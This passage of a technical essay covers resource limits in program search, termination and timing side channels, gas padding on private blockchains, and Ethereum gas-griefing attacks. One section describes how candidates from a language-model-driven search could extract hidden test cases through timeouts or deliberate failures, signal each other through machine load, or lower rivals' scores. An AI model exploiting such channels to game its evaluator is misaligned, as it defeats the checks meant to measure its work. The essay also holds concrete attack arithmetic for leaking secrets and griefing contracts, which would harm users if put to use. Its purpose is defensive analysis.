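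Researchers have studied the effect of limits on a population more closely for program size than for running time. In genetic programming, candidates are often trees of operations, and crossover creates a new one by replacing a branch of one parent with a branch from another. The trees tend to grow without getting better, a problem called bloat, so most systems set a maximum size or depth.

*The Effects of Size and Depth Limits on Tree Based Genetic Programming* (Crane and McPhee, 2006) examines such limits using a toy problem. A tree scores 1 if its root is labelled 1 and every other node is labelled 0. Any other tree scores 0, as does any tree above the limit. Larger trees therefore score no better than small ones, although the problem does cause bloat. The paper reports about 30 searches of 3,000 generations for each limit.

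Most trees were small and a few were much larger. With a limit of 118 nodes, trees became much rarer around that size rather than piling up there. This is probably because crossover often shrinks large trees. Without a limit, some trees of 118 nodes would have come from parents of 150 or 200 nodes, but the limit removes those parents.

Depth limits had an even less obvious effect. A binary tree of depth 17 can have 262,143 nodes, but under a depth limit of 17 the average tree had about 42, and the largest of nearly 100 million trees had 341. A limit can therefore control a whole population even when hardly any candidate comes near the size it allows. Many researchers had assumed that a depth limit of 17 hardly restricted anything. In *On the Strength of Size Limits in Linear Genetic Programming*, McPhee, Jarvis and Crane had already found that average size settles at a stable value under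 a strict limit and drifts within a range under a loose one.

In one run out of more than 300, trees with a depth limit of 23 averaged about 50,000 nodes, compared with about 70 in every other run with that limit, and some reached 3.7 million. The run took about eight hours instead of five minutes. Crane and McPhee at first suspected a bug, but the run was valid. By chance, its early trees had grown bushy instead of long and thin, and crossover kept them that way. A depth limit leaves the total size almost unrestricted, just as depth fuel leaves the number of steps almost unrestricted.

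The other study is *Crossover, Sampling, Bloat and the Harmful Effects of Size Limits* by Dignum and Poli (2008). When all programs scored the same, adding a length limit produced more very short programs. Dignum and Poli also scored programs on how well they determined whether an even number of four bits are 1. In those tests, the most common program length over 100 runs grew faster with a limit than without one for the first 10 or 15 generations. The lowest limits caused the fastest growth.

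Their explanation is that crossover with a length limit produces more very short programs, which usually can't solve the problem. Selection discards these and breeds from longer ones, so the average program size grows. Dignum and Poli recommend applying a limit only once that average has passed some threshold. However, Poli, McPhee and Vanneschi (2008), in *The impact of population size on code growth in GP*, point out that the theory behind this explanation assumes a large population and doesn't explain what it means for short programs to be unfit.

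The mechanism is specific to crossover, so there is little reason to expect it in a search where a language model writes the candidates. More generally, the limit alone does not determine where candidates end up. They thinned out near the limit on Crane and McPhee's problem, where larger trees scored no better, but grew quickly towards it on the parity problem, where short programs scored badly.

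### Transactions on the cheap side of a rule

A threshold inside a price list can attract programs in the same way as a time limit. One example is Ethereum's lower rate for data attached to a transaction that also does enough other work. Since an upgrade in 2025, the sender has paid the larger of two amounts of gas:

- 16 gas for each non-zero byte, plus the gas for everything else the transaction does
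- 40 gas for each non-zero byte, and nothing for the rest

(Both amounts leave out the basic charge for a transaction, and zero bytes use a quarter as much gas.) Suppose an attacker has 10 million gas and wants to fill a block with as many bytes as possible. A transaction that contains only data can have 250,000 bytes, because the second amount applies. At the lower rate, those bytes use only 4 million gas, so the attacker can spend the other 6 million on something else without increasing the total charge.

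The best use for the remaining gas is an access list, in which a transaction declares in advance which accounts and stored values it will use. The list also takes up space in the block, but the rule for data doesn't count those bytes. *Worst-Case Block Size and Calldata Repricing for Glamsterdam*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, describes this combination as the new worst case, with about two fifths of the gas going to data and three fifths to access lists. The two amounts are exactly equal at this point, and the higher rate would apply with any more data.

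The post proposes charging for access lists as data, which would remove the advantage of mixing the two. It also discusses raising the higher rate. At 60 gas per non-zero byte, the worst-case block would stay within 4 MiB at a block limit of 150 million gas. At a flat rate of 64 gas per byte, it would shrink to 2.25 MiB.

*Worst-Case Block Size and Calldata Repricing for Glamsterdam* stresses that these are adversarial constructions and that average blocks are small. It doesn't count the real transactions at the two-fifths mark. A program search that scored transactions by bytes per unit of gas would probably find that mark, much as the search in *Broken Metre* found contracts that ran slowly for the gas they used.

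### Three causes of a cluster

None of this work reports direct measurements of running times. The contest study mentions 1.98 seconds as an example but doesn't show how many programs ended that close to the limit, and the paper on AlphaEvolve doesn't report how much of their time the candidates used. The genetic programming studies measured size instead. We therefore don't know how strongly candidates cluster below a time limit in practice, and anyone who runs a search should look at their own data.

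If there is a cluster, it can have three quite different causes.

The candidates may be anytime programs, which turn extra time into better answers. This is usually what whoever designed the search wanted, if the programs will have the same limit in use and finish a sensible margin before it.

The best candidates may also be padded, meaning they do work that uses computing time without affecting the answer. An optimizer might find its best solution after 300 milliseconds and keep trying until 1,950. Unless running time counts against a candidate, selection doesn't favor removing the extra 1,650 milliseconds. Bloat is the equivalent in program size. Langdon's *Size Fair and Homologous Tree Genetic Programming Crossovers* tested two kinds of crossover that made programs grow considerably less without hurting performance, so much of the usual growth had evidently been useless.

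Finally, the candidates may be slow. A program that needs 1,950 milliseconds to produce any answer passes a limit of 2,000, but a slightly slower one times out and gets no score. Programs this close to the limit are the dangerous ones, because a small delay leaves the user with no answer.

### Telling the causes apart

Rerunning the best candidates under different conditions tells the typical cases apart. The table assumes that the anytime program and the padded program both read the clock and have access to the limit.

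| Change | Anytime program | Padded program | Slow program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the limit | Takes half the time, gives a somewhat worse answer | Takes half the time, gives the same answer | Times out |
| Double the limit | Takes twice the time, gives a somewhat better answer | Takes twice the time, gives the same answer | Takes the same time, gives the same answer |
| A machine 10% slower | Takes the same time, gives a slightly worse answer | Takes the same time, gives the same answer | Times out |

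The evaluator must pass the new limit to the program, not just stop it earlier. If a simulated annealing run is scheduled for 2 seconds and the evaluator stops it after 1, it will still be accepting many changes that worsen the solution, and its answer may be much poorer than if it had been scheduled for 1 second.

Programs that do a fixed amount of work are harder to classify. An anytime program that always makes 50,000 attempts, and happens to finish them in 1,950 milliseconds, times out at half the limit just like a slow program. So does a program that repeats a useless calculation a fixed number of times. Editing the program can help tell them apart. Halving the number of attempts slightly lowers the quality of the anytime program's result, and deleting the useless calculation changes only the running time. A truly slow program can't be sped up so easily. Until someone makes the edit,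 all three are equally suspect, because all three will fail on a slower machine.

Recording the best answer every 100 milliseconds during a run is also useful. If the last improvement usually comes at 300 milliseconds, the remaining time is unnecessary, at least on those cases. A few harder cases may still benefit from it.

Another test is to draw a new limit for each run, say between 1,500 and 2,500 milliseconds, and keep it hidden. A program set to run for 1,933 milliseconds then times out in about 43% of its runs, while one that finishes in 1,000 is unaffected. This works well as a one-off check but less well as a permanent rule. In the model above, a search that ran under this rule for long enough would settle on 1,500 milliseconds, the lowest possible limit, so the candidates would still cluster there. If the evaluator instead scores the last answer that a program saved before the cutoff,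 an anytime program gains nothing by stopping early.

None of these tests shows whether there are unusually many candidates near the limit in the first place. For that, the evaluator can fit a smooth curve to the running times further down and extend it to the limit. Economists use the same comparison to detect people who report incomes just below a tax threshold. Suppose the candidates are distributed like this:

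| Running time | Candidates |
|---|---|
| 1,500–1,600 ms | 50 |
| 1,600–1,700 ms | 47 |
| 1,700–1,800 ms | 44 |
| 1,800–1,900 ms | 41 |
| 1,900–2,000 ms | 120 |

The counts in the first four rows fall by three each time, so the last row should contain about 38 candidates. It contains 82 more, which is far more than chance would explain if the candidates were independent, since a count of 38 typically varies by about 6. If the last row contained 40 candidates, there would be no sign of clustering, and the histogram would still end abruptly at 2,000 milliseconds only because slower programs had timed out.

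Two mistakes can produce a false cluster. One is counting timeouts that the log recorded as 2,000 milliseconds. The other is treating the 82 extra programs as independent observations, when they may all descend from one ancestor that happened to run for 1,950 milliseconds. It is safer to compare several independent searches, or to repeat the search with a limit of 3,000 milliseconds. A cluster caused by the limit should move to just below 3,000. If it stays at 1,950, it has some other cause.

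### Lower limits and prices on time

When the best candidates are fragile, the easiest remedy is to search under a stricter limit than the one that will apply in use. With a limit of 1,800 milliseconds during the search, the best fixed plan in the model is about 1,733 milliseconds. On a machine 5% slower, that plan takes about 1,820 milliseconds, well within a real limit of 2,000. The loss in quality is about 0.16 points. The best candidates will still cluster near the search limit, but that is safely below the real one.

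Deducting points for running time removes the reason for the cluster at the limit. Suppose the evaluator deducts 2 points per second. Running for another millisecond is then worthwhile only if it adds more than 0.002 points, which it does up to about 721 milliseconds. On the slower machine, the same program takes 757 milliseconds and loses 0.07 points, whereas the program that sat at the hard limit lost almost everything. Padding now loses points too, so selection will tend to remove it.

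The penalty for running time has to be high enough to keep the best candidates from running to the limit. Below about 0.7 points per second, running longer improves the score all the way to the 2,000-millisecond limit. PAR-10 has a very low penalty, since an answer just before the limit is worth 90% as much as an immediate one. Candidates that can gain more than the lost 10% by running longer will still run to the limit.

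Deducting points for running time also has disadvantages. Somebody has to decide how many points a second is worth, which is easy if the program will run on rented machines and hard if nobody knows yet how people will use it. Random variation in running time also affects every score. At 2 points per second, a run that is 20 milliseconds faster by luck gains 0.04 points, which may be enough to decide between two good candidates. A deterministic counter avoids this, but if it undercounts an operation, every candidate that uses that operation gains an advantage, not only those near the limit.

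A time penalty cannot stop an endless loop, so a hard limit is still needed. The limit can be generous, because a candidate that comes near it will already have lost most of its score. A compromise is to deduct nothing at first and then more and more as the limit approaches, as some training methods for language models do with long answers. In the model, a penalty that rises steadily from 0 at 1,600 milliseconds to 11 points at 2,000 deducts 0.0275 points per millisecond, far more than the extra time can add. The best plan is then to run for close to 1,600 milliseconds, and a program that takes 5% longer than planned loses about 2 points instead of all of them.

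## Measuring what a cutoff reveals

Rerunning a candidate under different limits shows how long it needs, which helps whoever runs the search. An attacker can use the same method to learn about a program's private data. If the data affect how long the program runs, each cutoff reveals something about them.

This is the termination channel: information that a program passes on by whether, or when, it stops. It exists even if the program reads nothing and prints nothing. The following program contains a salary, and `skip` does nothing:

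```
salary := 52000 ;
while salary > 50000 do skip
```

An observer who knows the second line but not the first, and who sees a timeout, knows that the salary is above 50,000.

A run under a fixed budget either finishes or times out, so an observer learns at most one bit from it, but that bit can reveal an exact value. If a program looped forever only when `salary = 52000`, a timeout would reveal the exact salary. For most salaries, the program would finish and the observer would learn almost nothing.

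An observer who may choose the budget can learn much more from a different loop:

```
while salary do salary := salary - 1
```

In the interpreter `run`, each pass uses one unit of fuel, so the program finishes exactly when the budget is at least as large as the salary. Suppose the salary is between 0 and 1,048,575. The observer first tries a budget of 524,287. If the program finishes, the salary is in the lower half of the range; otherwise, it is in the upper half. Each further run halves the remaining range, so after 20 runs only one value is left.

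In *Multi-run security*, Birgisson and Sabelfeld measure such a leak as the base-2 logarithm of the number of cases an observer can tell apart over all possible runs. For the loop above, this gives log₂ 1,048,576 = 20 bits, and further runs add nothing. An evaluator that publishes the fuel used reveals all 20 bits in a single run.

### Noninterference

Noninterference means that secrets do not affect what an observer sees. *Securing concurrent programs with dynamic information-flow control* (Buiras, 2014) explains it by comparing two runs of a program whose inputs differ only in their secret parts. The program is noninterfering if the observer can't tell the runs apart, whatever the secrets are.

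Most tools that check programs for leaks enforce a weaker condition, termination-insensitive noninterference. In its simplest form, this compares two runs only if both finish. The following program meets the weaker condition, because `public` is 0 at the end of every run that has an end:

```
if secret = 0 then (while 1 do skip) else skip ;
public := 0
```

Ignoring termination is convenient because a tool that accounted for it would have to prove that loops stop, or forbid loops whose conditions depend on a secret, and either way would reject many harmless programs. People often justified the weaker condition by saying that a program that meets it leaks at most one bit per run.

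### Output before the stop

In 2008, Askarov, Hunt and colleagues, in *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit*, showed that this is wrong for programs that produce output along the way. Their main example counts upwards and hangs when it reaches the secret:

```
for i = 0 to 4294967295 do
    output i ;
    if i = secret then (while 1 do skip) else skip
```

If a program outputs each number as it counts and loops forever when it reaches the secret, the last number to appear is the secret. Yet the checkers Jif for Java, FlowCaml for Caml and the SPARK Examiner for Ada accept programs of this kind, because the counting loop doesn't use the secret and the branch that does outputs nothing. A crash reveals the secret as well as an endless loop does, for example if the program exhausts its stack when it reaches the secret.

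To measure the speed of the leak, Askarov and colleagues ran a FlowCaml version that stored each number in shared memory instead of printing it. A second process checked the number periodically and treated the program as hung once the number stopped changing. This setup extracted a 32-bit secret in under six seconds on a 3 GHz processor.

Each additional bit doubles the time. A credit card number with 15 significant digits has about 50 bits and would take roughly 18½ days. A 128-bit encryption key would take about 10²² years.

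Askarov and colleagues also proved that no program accepted by such a checker can do fundamentally better in a single run. The secret can't change the value of any output, only whether the next one appears, so for a given public input, every possible run outputs the beginning of the same sequence. An observer who waits for up to t outputs can distinguish at most t + 1 cases, because the sequence may stop before any of the t outputs or not at all. A secret of N bits has 2ᴺ possible values, so an observer must be prepared to wait for at least 2ᴺ − 1 outputs to be certain of identifying it.

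The outputs also do little to improve an observer's guess at the secret. If all values of the secret are equally likely, the chance of guessing it rises from 1/2ᴺ to at most (t + 1)/2ᴺ. For a 128-bit key, watching a billion outputs raises that chance to at most about 3 in 10³⁰.

This is reassuring for randomly generated keys, but not for a password chosen from the 10,000 most common ones, since a program can go through that list in a fraction of a second.

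### Repeated runs and parallel processes

The proof also assumes that the observer sees only one run. Birgisson and Sabelfeld consider a program that someone can run repeatedly with new public inputs:

```
while secret & mask do skip
```

The operator `&` compares two numbers bit by bit. With `mask` set to 1, the program hangs if the last binary digit of the secret is 1. Setting `mask` to 2, 4, 8 and so on tests each earlier digit in turn. Recovering the whole secret takes one run per bit, and each run satisfies termination-insensitive noninterference. A quick test with a program that Jif had approved extracted about one bit per second, treating a timeout as a sign that the program had hung. At that rate, extracting a credit card number takes less than a minute instead of 18½ days, and a 128-bit key takes about two minutes.

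Repeating a run reveals nothing new if the observer can't change anything between runs. Birgisson and Sabelfeld therefore designed a type system that prevents secrets and observer-controlled values from jointly affecting whether a program terminates. A program it accepts reveals at most one bit in total through the termination channel, however many times it runs.

An observer who chooses the budget defeats this protection from outside the program. The type system accepts the salary loop because the loop has no public input, but the budget acts as one by helping to determine whether the run finishes. The person who submits a program should therefore not be able to set its budget, at least if the program handles somebody else's secrets.

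Concurrency lets a single run leak information faster. Suppose a program starts 32 processes, one for each bit of a secret. Each process hangs if its bit is 1 and outputs its number if the bit is 0. After a short wait, the missing numbers reveal all 32 bits, whereas the counting program may need more than four billion outputs to do the same. *Precise Enforcement of Progress-Sensitive Security* (Moore, Askarov and Chong, 2012) describes the leak as linear in the number of processes.

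In *Addressing covert termination and timing channels in concurrent information flow systems*, Stefan, Russo and colleagues prevent a program's termination or timing from revealing secrets by running computations that depend on those secrets in separate threads. Before another thread can check whether one of these has finished, it must accept the same secrecy label, after which it can no longer write to public outputs. They implemented this in a Haskell library and used it to build a web server that restricts untrusted applications.

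### Timeouts in a sandboxed search

In a program search, the secrets may be hidden test cases. The evaluator runs each candidate in a sandbox without network or file system access and returns only a report. A candidate can still hang whenever, say, the first number in a test case is even.

How much a cutoff reveals depends on the report. If the report lists which of 100 hidden cases timed out, each candidate can reveal up to 100 bits. If it gives only the number of timeouts, there are 101 possible reports, so each candidate reveals at most 6.7 bits. A single pass-or-fail result reveals at most one bit. Over a search with 180 candidates, these limits add up to 18,000, about 1,200 and 180 bits, respectively.

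A wrong answer can reveal the same information as a timeout, since a candidate program can be written to fail a case instead of hanging. Hiding the timeouts therefore doesn't help if the report lists which cases failed. The evaluator has to count every outcome returned to the search or to the language model writing the candidates.

A wall-clock cutoff also lets information flow in the other direction, from the machine's load to a program's result. A pure program (one whose result depends only on its input) that needs 0.9 seconds of processor time will miss a one-second limit if another candidate takes up half the processor's time. Two candidates could use this to communicate, and one could lower a competitor's score by keeping the machine busy.

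Kashyap, Wiedermann and Hardekopf point out in *Timing- and Termination-Sensitive Secure Information Flow* that noninterference can also protect integrity, by requiring that untrusted data not affect trusted events. A score that changes with the load from an untrusted candidate violates this requirement.

Deterministic fuel closes this input channel, because a busy machine doesn't change the number of steps. Buiras describes a similar fix for LIO, a Haskell library that tracks secrets as a program runs. When the system switched between threads after a fixed time, a secret could affect the processor's cache, which changed how far another thread got before the switch. Switching after a fixed number of instructions removed the leak for programs on a single processor.

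However, fuel doesn't keep a program from using too much memory. Kashyap and colleagues describe a computation that uses up nearly all the memory, so the next one fails. Each candidate therefore needs its own memory limit as well as its own fuel.

Under fuel, the salary loop's output still reveals whether the salary exceeds the budget, without the random variation that might blur a wall-clock measurement. An observer with a clock can also see how long the loop ran before it stopped.

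### Fixed fuel and padding

The main remedies leave different leaks open:

| Remedy | What an observer can still learn | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed fuel | One bit per run, plus the running time if the observer has a clock | Only the metering |
| Padding every run to the full budget | Whether the run timed out | Every result takes as long as the slowest allowed |
| Releasing results at scheduled times | Roughly how long the run took, and whether it timed out | Delays, typically up to the length of the run |
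| Progress-sensitive type system | Nothing through termination, or at most a set allowance | Some harmless programs are unusable |

Fixed fuel is enough if one bit per run is acceptable and observers can't measure time. Because the outcome never changes for the same program and input, repeating the run reveals nothing more. Running a new program can reveal something new, though, so the evaluator may also have to limit the number of submissions.

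Padding hides the running time by holding every result until the full budget has run out. In the earlier example of a search with a 5-second limit, every candidate would take 5 seconds, so one processor would get through 17,280 candidates a day instead of about 91,000.

The evaluator can avoid most of this loss by starting the next candidate immediately and holding back only the result. This works if the observer sees only the report, but someone running a program on the same machine may notice when the first candidate stops using the processor or the cache.

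Padding hides timeouts only if the budget covers the slowest possible run, which can add an enormous amount of running time for ordinary software. In *Tail Victims in Termination Timing Channel Defenses beyond Cryptographic Kernels*, Wei, Harris and colleagues discuss a faster method for databases with private records, in which slow queries are ended early and the rest are padded. This makes the answers less accurate and can still multiply the running time by 2.5 to 6. A program search can do something simpler and report timeouts and wrong answers alike as failures.

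### Releasing results on a schedule

Predictive mitigation is a compromise between full padding and no protection. The system predicts when a result will be ready and holds back any early result until then. If a result is late, the system makes a longer prediction. Askarov, Zhang and Myers (2010) introduced the method in *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels* and showed that it can keep the leak below any chosen bound, with some loss of performance.

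For a single run, the system might release the result only at fixed times that double from 1 millisecond to 1,048,576. Without this schedule, an observer who could measure the running time to the millisecond would learn up to 20 bits. The schedule has only 21 possible release times, so the timing reveals at most log₂ 21, or about 4.4 bits. For a run that takes at least a millisecond, the added delay is shorter than the run itself.

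A similar count bounds the leak from a long series of results. Suppose the system starts by releasing one result per second and doubles the interval whenever the next result isn't ready in time. The schedule is otherwise predictable, so an observer learns something from the timing only when a result is late. The kth delay can't occur before 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᵏ⁻¹ = 2ᵏ − 1 seconds have passed, so there can be at most 16 delays in a day. Each happens at one of 86,400 possible seconds and so reveals at most 16.4 bits, for a total of at most about 262 bits. A channel that leaked one bit per second would reveal 86,400 bits in a day. In general, the leak over T seconds is at most about (log₂ T)² bits.

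The drawback of this bound is that a few slow results delay all the later ones. After 16 delays, the system would release a result only every 18 hours. Zhang, Askarov and Myers (2011), in *Predictive mitigation of timing channels in interactive systems*, improve the predictions by letting them depend on any public information. For example, an evaluator could use a longer interval for large public test cases without revealing anything new.

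All these bounds apply only to the timing. If the result itself is "timeout", that is a further bit, whenever the system releases it.

Particular secrets can also leak seriously even when the total leak is low. Wei and colleagues tested whether an attacker could use loading time alone to tell which of 200 popular websites somebody was loading in Chrome. The attacker had 25 earlier measurements for each site, took 8 new ones and made three guesses. Without protection, the right site was among the three guesses 69.8% of the time on average. Predictive mitigation reduced this to 10.7%, but the attacker still identified close to 9% of the sites with more than 90% accuracy.

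The exposed sites tended to have loading times near a release time. If the system releases results after 4 and 8 seconds, a page that takes between 3.9 and 4.1 seconds will sometimes appear at 4 and sometimes at 8. Few other pages show that pattern, so an observer can use it to identify the page. Some inputs were easier to identify with the protection than without it, and it was hard to predict which. Anyone who adopts the method should therefore test individual secrets rather than rely on the average.

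Adding random delays is even less dependable. In the same tests, the delays reduced the attacker's accuracy from 56.5% to 17% for a program that analyses graphs, but left it at 41.5% for the browser. An attacker who can repeat the measurement can also average out much of the randomness.

### Type systems that take termination into account

A progress-sensitive type system checks that secrets can't determine whether a program reaches its next public output. Older systems of this kind rejected every loop whose condition depends on a secret. Moore and colleagues give a harmless example that such a rule excludes:

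```
while secret > 0 do secret := secret - stride ;
output 1
```

If `stride` is public and positive, the loop always ends, so the output reveals nothing. The system uses a component called an oracle, which tries to prove that the loop ends while the program is running. The oracle may use the actual value of `stride`, but not the value of the secret. If it succeeds, the program continues. Otherwise, the system stops the program. Stopping is safe because the decision depends only on public information.

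The system can also allow a limited leak. Each loop that might reveal something through its termination uses up part of an allowance, and the program has to stop when the allowance runs out. *Language-based control and mitigation of timing channels* (Zhang, Askarov and Myers, 2012) similarly bounds how much programs that pass its type checker can leak through timing, by combining the type system with predictive mitigation.

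Moore and colleagues modified the Jif compiler to find suspicious loops and tried it on a large existing program. They inspected every loop it reported and could easily see why each was sure to end. The method therefore looks practical for carefully written code, but a search that mutates programs at random would produce many loops that no oracle can analyze.

Even a perfect termination oracle wouldn't be enough to prevent leaks under a budget. With `stride` equal to 1, the loop is certain to end whether the secret is 5 or a trillion, but under most limits it will finish with 5 and time out with a trillion. The type system would have to prove a bound on the number of steps that depends only on public values.

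Bay and Askarov, in *Reconciling progress-insensitive noninterference and declassification*, describe a consensus that ignoring termination is acceptable for trusted code, where the aim is to catch accidents, but not for untrusted code. Many systems contain both, so Bay and Askarov let a programmer mark a block whose termination may become public and run untrusted code inside it, while the rest of the program follows the strict rule. Candidates in a search are untrusted code, so the strict rule is the sensible default for them.

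Secure multi-execution avoids restrictions on loops by running a separate copy of the program for each level of secrecy. The public copy never receives the secrets, so they can't affect when it stops. Kashyap and colleagues show that this guarantee depends on how the system schedules the copies, since a public copy that has to wait for a secret one can still leak information.

A program search can apply the same idea without special software by using only public test cases for guidance and saving the hidden ones for a final evaluation, whose results never go back to the search. The disadvantage is that the hidden cases can't help the search find better candidates.

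### Gas padding on private blockchains

Secret Network is a blockchain that keeps contract data private by running contracts inside an enclave, a protected part of the processor. But the total gas used by each call is public. Secret Network's *Gas Evaporation & Tracking* warns that an attacker can usually tell from this total whether someone using a standard token contract transferred tokens, created a viewing key or changed a spending allowance. The total may also reveal how many times a loop ran.

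The forum post *Gas Privacy in Secret Contracts* gives the example of a game in which players guess a four-digit PIN. The contract checks one digit at a time and stops at the first wrong one, so a correct digit raises the gas used. A player can therefore find the digits one by one in at most 40 guesses, although there are 10,000 possible PINs. Unlike time measurements, gas figures contain no noise, so one call per guess is enough. A reply advises contract authors to compare the whole PIN using the same amount of work every time.

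For cases where that is impractical, Secret Network introduced "evaporation", which deliberately uses up extra gas. Regalia and Adams drafted its specification, *Evaporation*, in April 2023. The sender includes a gas target in the call. Before the contract finishes, it checks how much gas it has used and burns whatever remains of the target. With a target of 100,000, a call that has used 62,000 burns another 38,000, and the sender pays for all 100,000.

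The target has to be high enough for the method that uses the most gas. In the sample contract in Secret Network's *Mitigate privacy risks*, a call that has already exceeded its target burns no extra gas, so its real gas use becomes public. Senders must also use the same target for every method, since otherwise the target would reveal which one they called. The guide pads messages, replies and stored data too, because their lengths can reveal the same information.

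Sapphire, a private blockchain from the Oasis project, has a similar function, `padGas`. Oasis' *Security* explains that `padGas` covers only the gas used for execution, so the size of a transaction remains visible. It also doesn't cover differences in gas use within other contracts that the padded contract calls, unless those contracts pad their own gas.

Oasis also shows how the order of two checks can reveal a balance. A function for withdrawing tokens from someone else's account first checks that the account has enough tokens and then that the caller has permission. A call from an attacker without permission always fails, but it uses more gas if it reaches the second check. By varying the amount, the attacker can find a balance of up to a million tokens in about 20 calls, just as the observer found the salary. Checking permission first prevents this, because every call from this attacker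 then fails at the same point. Padding at the end of the function would not help, because a failed check ends the call before the padding runs.

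## Reviewing code that reads its own remaining budget

The Oasis withdrawal function leaks a balance because its gas use depends on the data. It can do more damage when a program's behavior depends on its remaining gas. An Ethereum contract can read how much gas it has left and behave differently when there is little. It does so with the EVM operation GAS, which Solidity, the main language for Ethereum contracts, provides as the function `gasleft()`.

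Reading the remaining budget has sensible uses. A contract that pays a long list of people can stop before it runs out of gas and continue in a later transaction. Another can measure how much gas a job used and refund whoever sent the transaction.

Letting a program read its remaining budget removes a guarantee that held for the interpreter `run`, where extra fuel never changed a finished result. Ethereum contracts can read their remaining gas and catch the failure of an inner call, so the same call with the same data can finish with different results under different gas limits.

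### The caller chooses the number

Suppose an exchange contract fetches a fresh price from an outside source before each trade, but skips this step when less than 200,000 gas remains. The programmer wanted to keep small trades cheap. But a trader who prefers the old price can get it by sending the trade with just little enough gas to fall below that threshold.

The trader can also call the exchange through a small contract that passes on exactly 199,000 gas. EVM Threat Models, a security reference for EVM operations, accordingly treats the result of GAS as a value the caller controls. A reviewer should treat `gasleft()` as untrusted input.

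### What an inner call receives

Since the 2016 repricing, a contract that calls another can pass on at most 63/64 of its remaining gas. With 1,000,000 gas left, the inner call gets at most 984,375 and the outer contract keeps at least 15,625. The limit applies again at each nested call, so at most about 854,000 gas is available ten levels down, and about half the original million 44 levels down.

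An inner call can receive less gas than the contract requests for it. If the contract requests 300,000 but can pass on only 200,000, the call starts with 200,000 without raising an error.

If the inner call fails, the node undoes that call's changes, but the outer contract can carry on. If the inner call ran out of gas, the outer contract has only the 1/64 it kept. If the inner call instead stopped deliberately, with the REVERT operation, the outer contract also gets back whatever gas that call had not used.

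### Insufficient gas griefing

In insufficient gas griefing, somebody supplies just enough gas for an outer call to finish while an inner call fails. *What Is Gas Griefing?* describes the danger for relayers, which submit transactions for users who have only signed a message. The relayer's contract typically marks the message as used, so that nobody can submit it twice, and then carries out the user's request as an inner call. If the contract doesn't check whether that call succeeded, whoever submits the message can use it up without doing what the user asked.

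Suppose the user's request needs 300,000 gas and the contract needs another 2,000 afterwards to finish. If 290,000 gas is left before the inner call, the request gets 285,469 and fails. The contract still has 4,531, so it finishes normally, and the user's signature is used up.

More generally, suppose the inner call needs N gas and uses all it receives before failing, and the outer contract needs H gas afterwards. The attacker has to leave an amount G before the call such that

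63G/64 < N and G/64 ≥ H.

Such a G exists only if N is greater than 63 × H. For the relayer, 63 × H is 126,000, so the attacker can use any amount from 128,000 to roughly 304,700.

The inequality also shows that the safety checks that need the most gas are the easiest to make run out of it. 0x18a6 (2025) describes a code review example in which a contract calls a gas-intensive verification before it pays out money. If the verification returns "false", the contract stops. But the call is inside Solidity's `try`, which lets a contract continue after an inner call fails, and the `catch` block that should handle the failure is empty. The contract therefore still pays if the verification runs out of gas. If the payment needs 40,000 gas, a caller can exploit this when the verification needs more than 2.52 million.

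An empty `catch` is a bug at any gas limit, since verification might also fail, rather than return "false", when the proof is invalid. The relayer's contract is harder to fix, because it must tolerate requests that fail for good reasons. Usually, the message that the user signs includes a gas amount. Before making the call, the contract checks that 63/64 of its remaining gas covers this amount, with a margin for the call itself. If it doesn't, the contract reverts the whole transaction, so the message remains unused and anyone can resubmit it with enough gas.

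### A safeguard that nobody designed

Many contracts do something when an inner call fails, such as recording the failure:

```
try target.execute() {
    // nothing more to do
} catch {
    failed = true;
}
```

If `failed` has never been set, the last assignment creates a new storage slot, which uses 22,100 gas under the main network's rules in early December 2026. With 1,000,000 gas left before the call, an attacker can make `execute` run out, but this leaves the handler only 15,625, so it runs out too. Nothing catches this second failure, so the node undoes the entire transaction, though the attacker still pays the fee.

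By the same inequality, this protection fails when `execute` needs more than 63 × 22,100 gas, or about 1.39 million. An attacker can then leave enough gas for the handler to run while giving `execute` too little to finish.

The margin is narrower if the inner call checks its own gas. In an example from the forum discussion *EIP-8037*, the inner contract reverts at once if it has less than 20,000 gas. The unused gas goes back to the outer contract, which can then have about 20,300 left, still too little for a handler that needs 22,100. However, if the sender names the storage slot in an access list beforehand, writing to it takes only 20,000 gas, and the handler may have just enough.

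Developers nevertheless came to rely on the safeguard, some deliberately. According to BTC-ECHO, some developers write contracts on the assumption that too little gas will remain for the follow-up work, so that the whole transaction is rolled back.

### Two budgets in one transaction

Glamsterdam will change this arithmetic because EIP-8037 counts gas for new state separately. According to Reactive Network's *Glamsterdam Gives Ethereum a Second Gas Meter*, senders will still set one limit per transaction, and Ethereum will divide that amount between two budgets, a normal one and a reserve that pays for new state. The normal budget is capped at 16,777,216 gas, and only gas above that cap goes into the reserve. State charges use the reserve first, then the normal budget.

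Two other rules matter for the handler. GAS returns only the normal budget, and a contract that limits the gas for an inner call limits only that budget, so the inner call still receives the whole reserve.

According to BTC-ECHO, the security firm ChainSecurity calculated that a new slot could use 110,020 gas in some circumstances, made up of 97,920 state gas and 12,100 for execution. An attacker can set a gas limit of 17,000,000, which creates a reserve of 222,784, and then call the target with only 1,000,000 normal gas.

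| Rules | Normal gas the handler needs | Normal gas it has | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Glamsterdam | 22,100 | 15,625 | Whole transaction undone |
| Glamsterdam, empty reserve | 110,020 | 15,625 | Whole transaction undone |
| Glamsterdam, reserve of 97,920 or more | 12,100 | 15,625 | Failure recorded permanently |

So the safeguard gets stronger for ordinary transactions and disappears when the sender wants it to.

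An attacker may not need the high limit. According to a review in the forum discussion, the proposal's guiding principle is to use state gas "if and only if new state is created". If the inner call creates a slot and then fails, the slot is removed and its 97,920 gas is returned. Together with the 15,625 that the outer contract kept, this makes 113,545, enough for the handler, which needs 110,020. At a meeting in April, developers were still debating how to return state gas after a failure, according to the summary in *Glamsterdam Repricings #5, April 1, 2026* (2026).

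Handlers that write several slots gain the most. For example, a handler that shuts down a protocol by writing five new values needs 110,500 gas today, but with a full reserve it would need only 60,500 normal gas.

The same rules can also break valid calls. Suppose a contract gives an inner call a fixed 50,000 gas, and that call writes one new slot. This works today. After the upgrade, it fails if the reserve is empty, because the slot's 110,020 gas must then come out of the call's 50,000. It works if the sender happens to have filled the reserve, but the contract's author doesn't control whether that happens.

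### From the August replay to the December test

The forum contributors who described the gas check asked whether anyone had searched for contracts with this problem. One person called fixed gas checks a bad habit, since Ethereum had changed its gas charges before, and advised contract authors to migrate before the upgrade. The contributors answered that some popular contracts use such checks and are hard to migrate.

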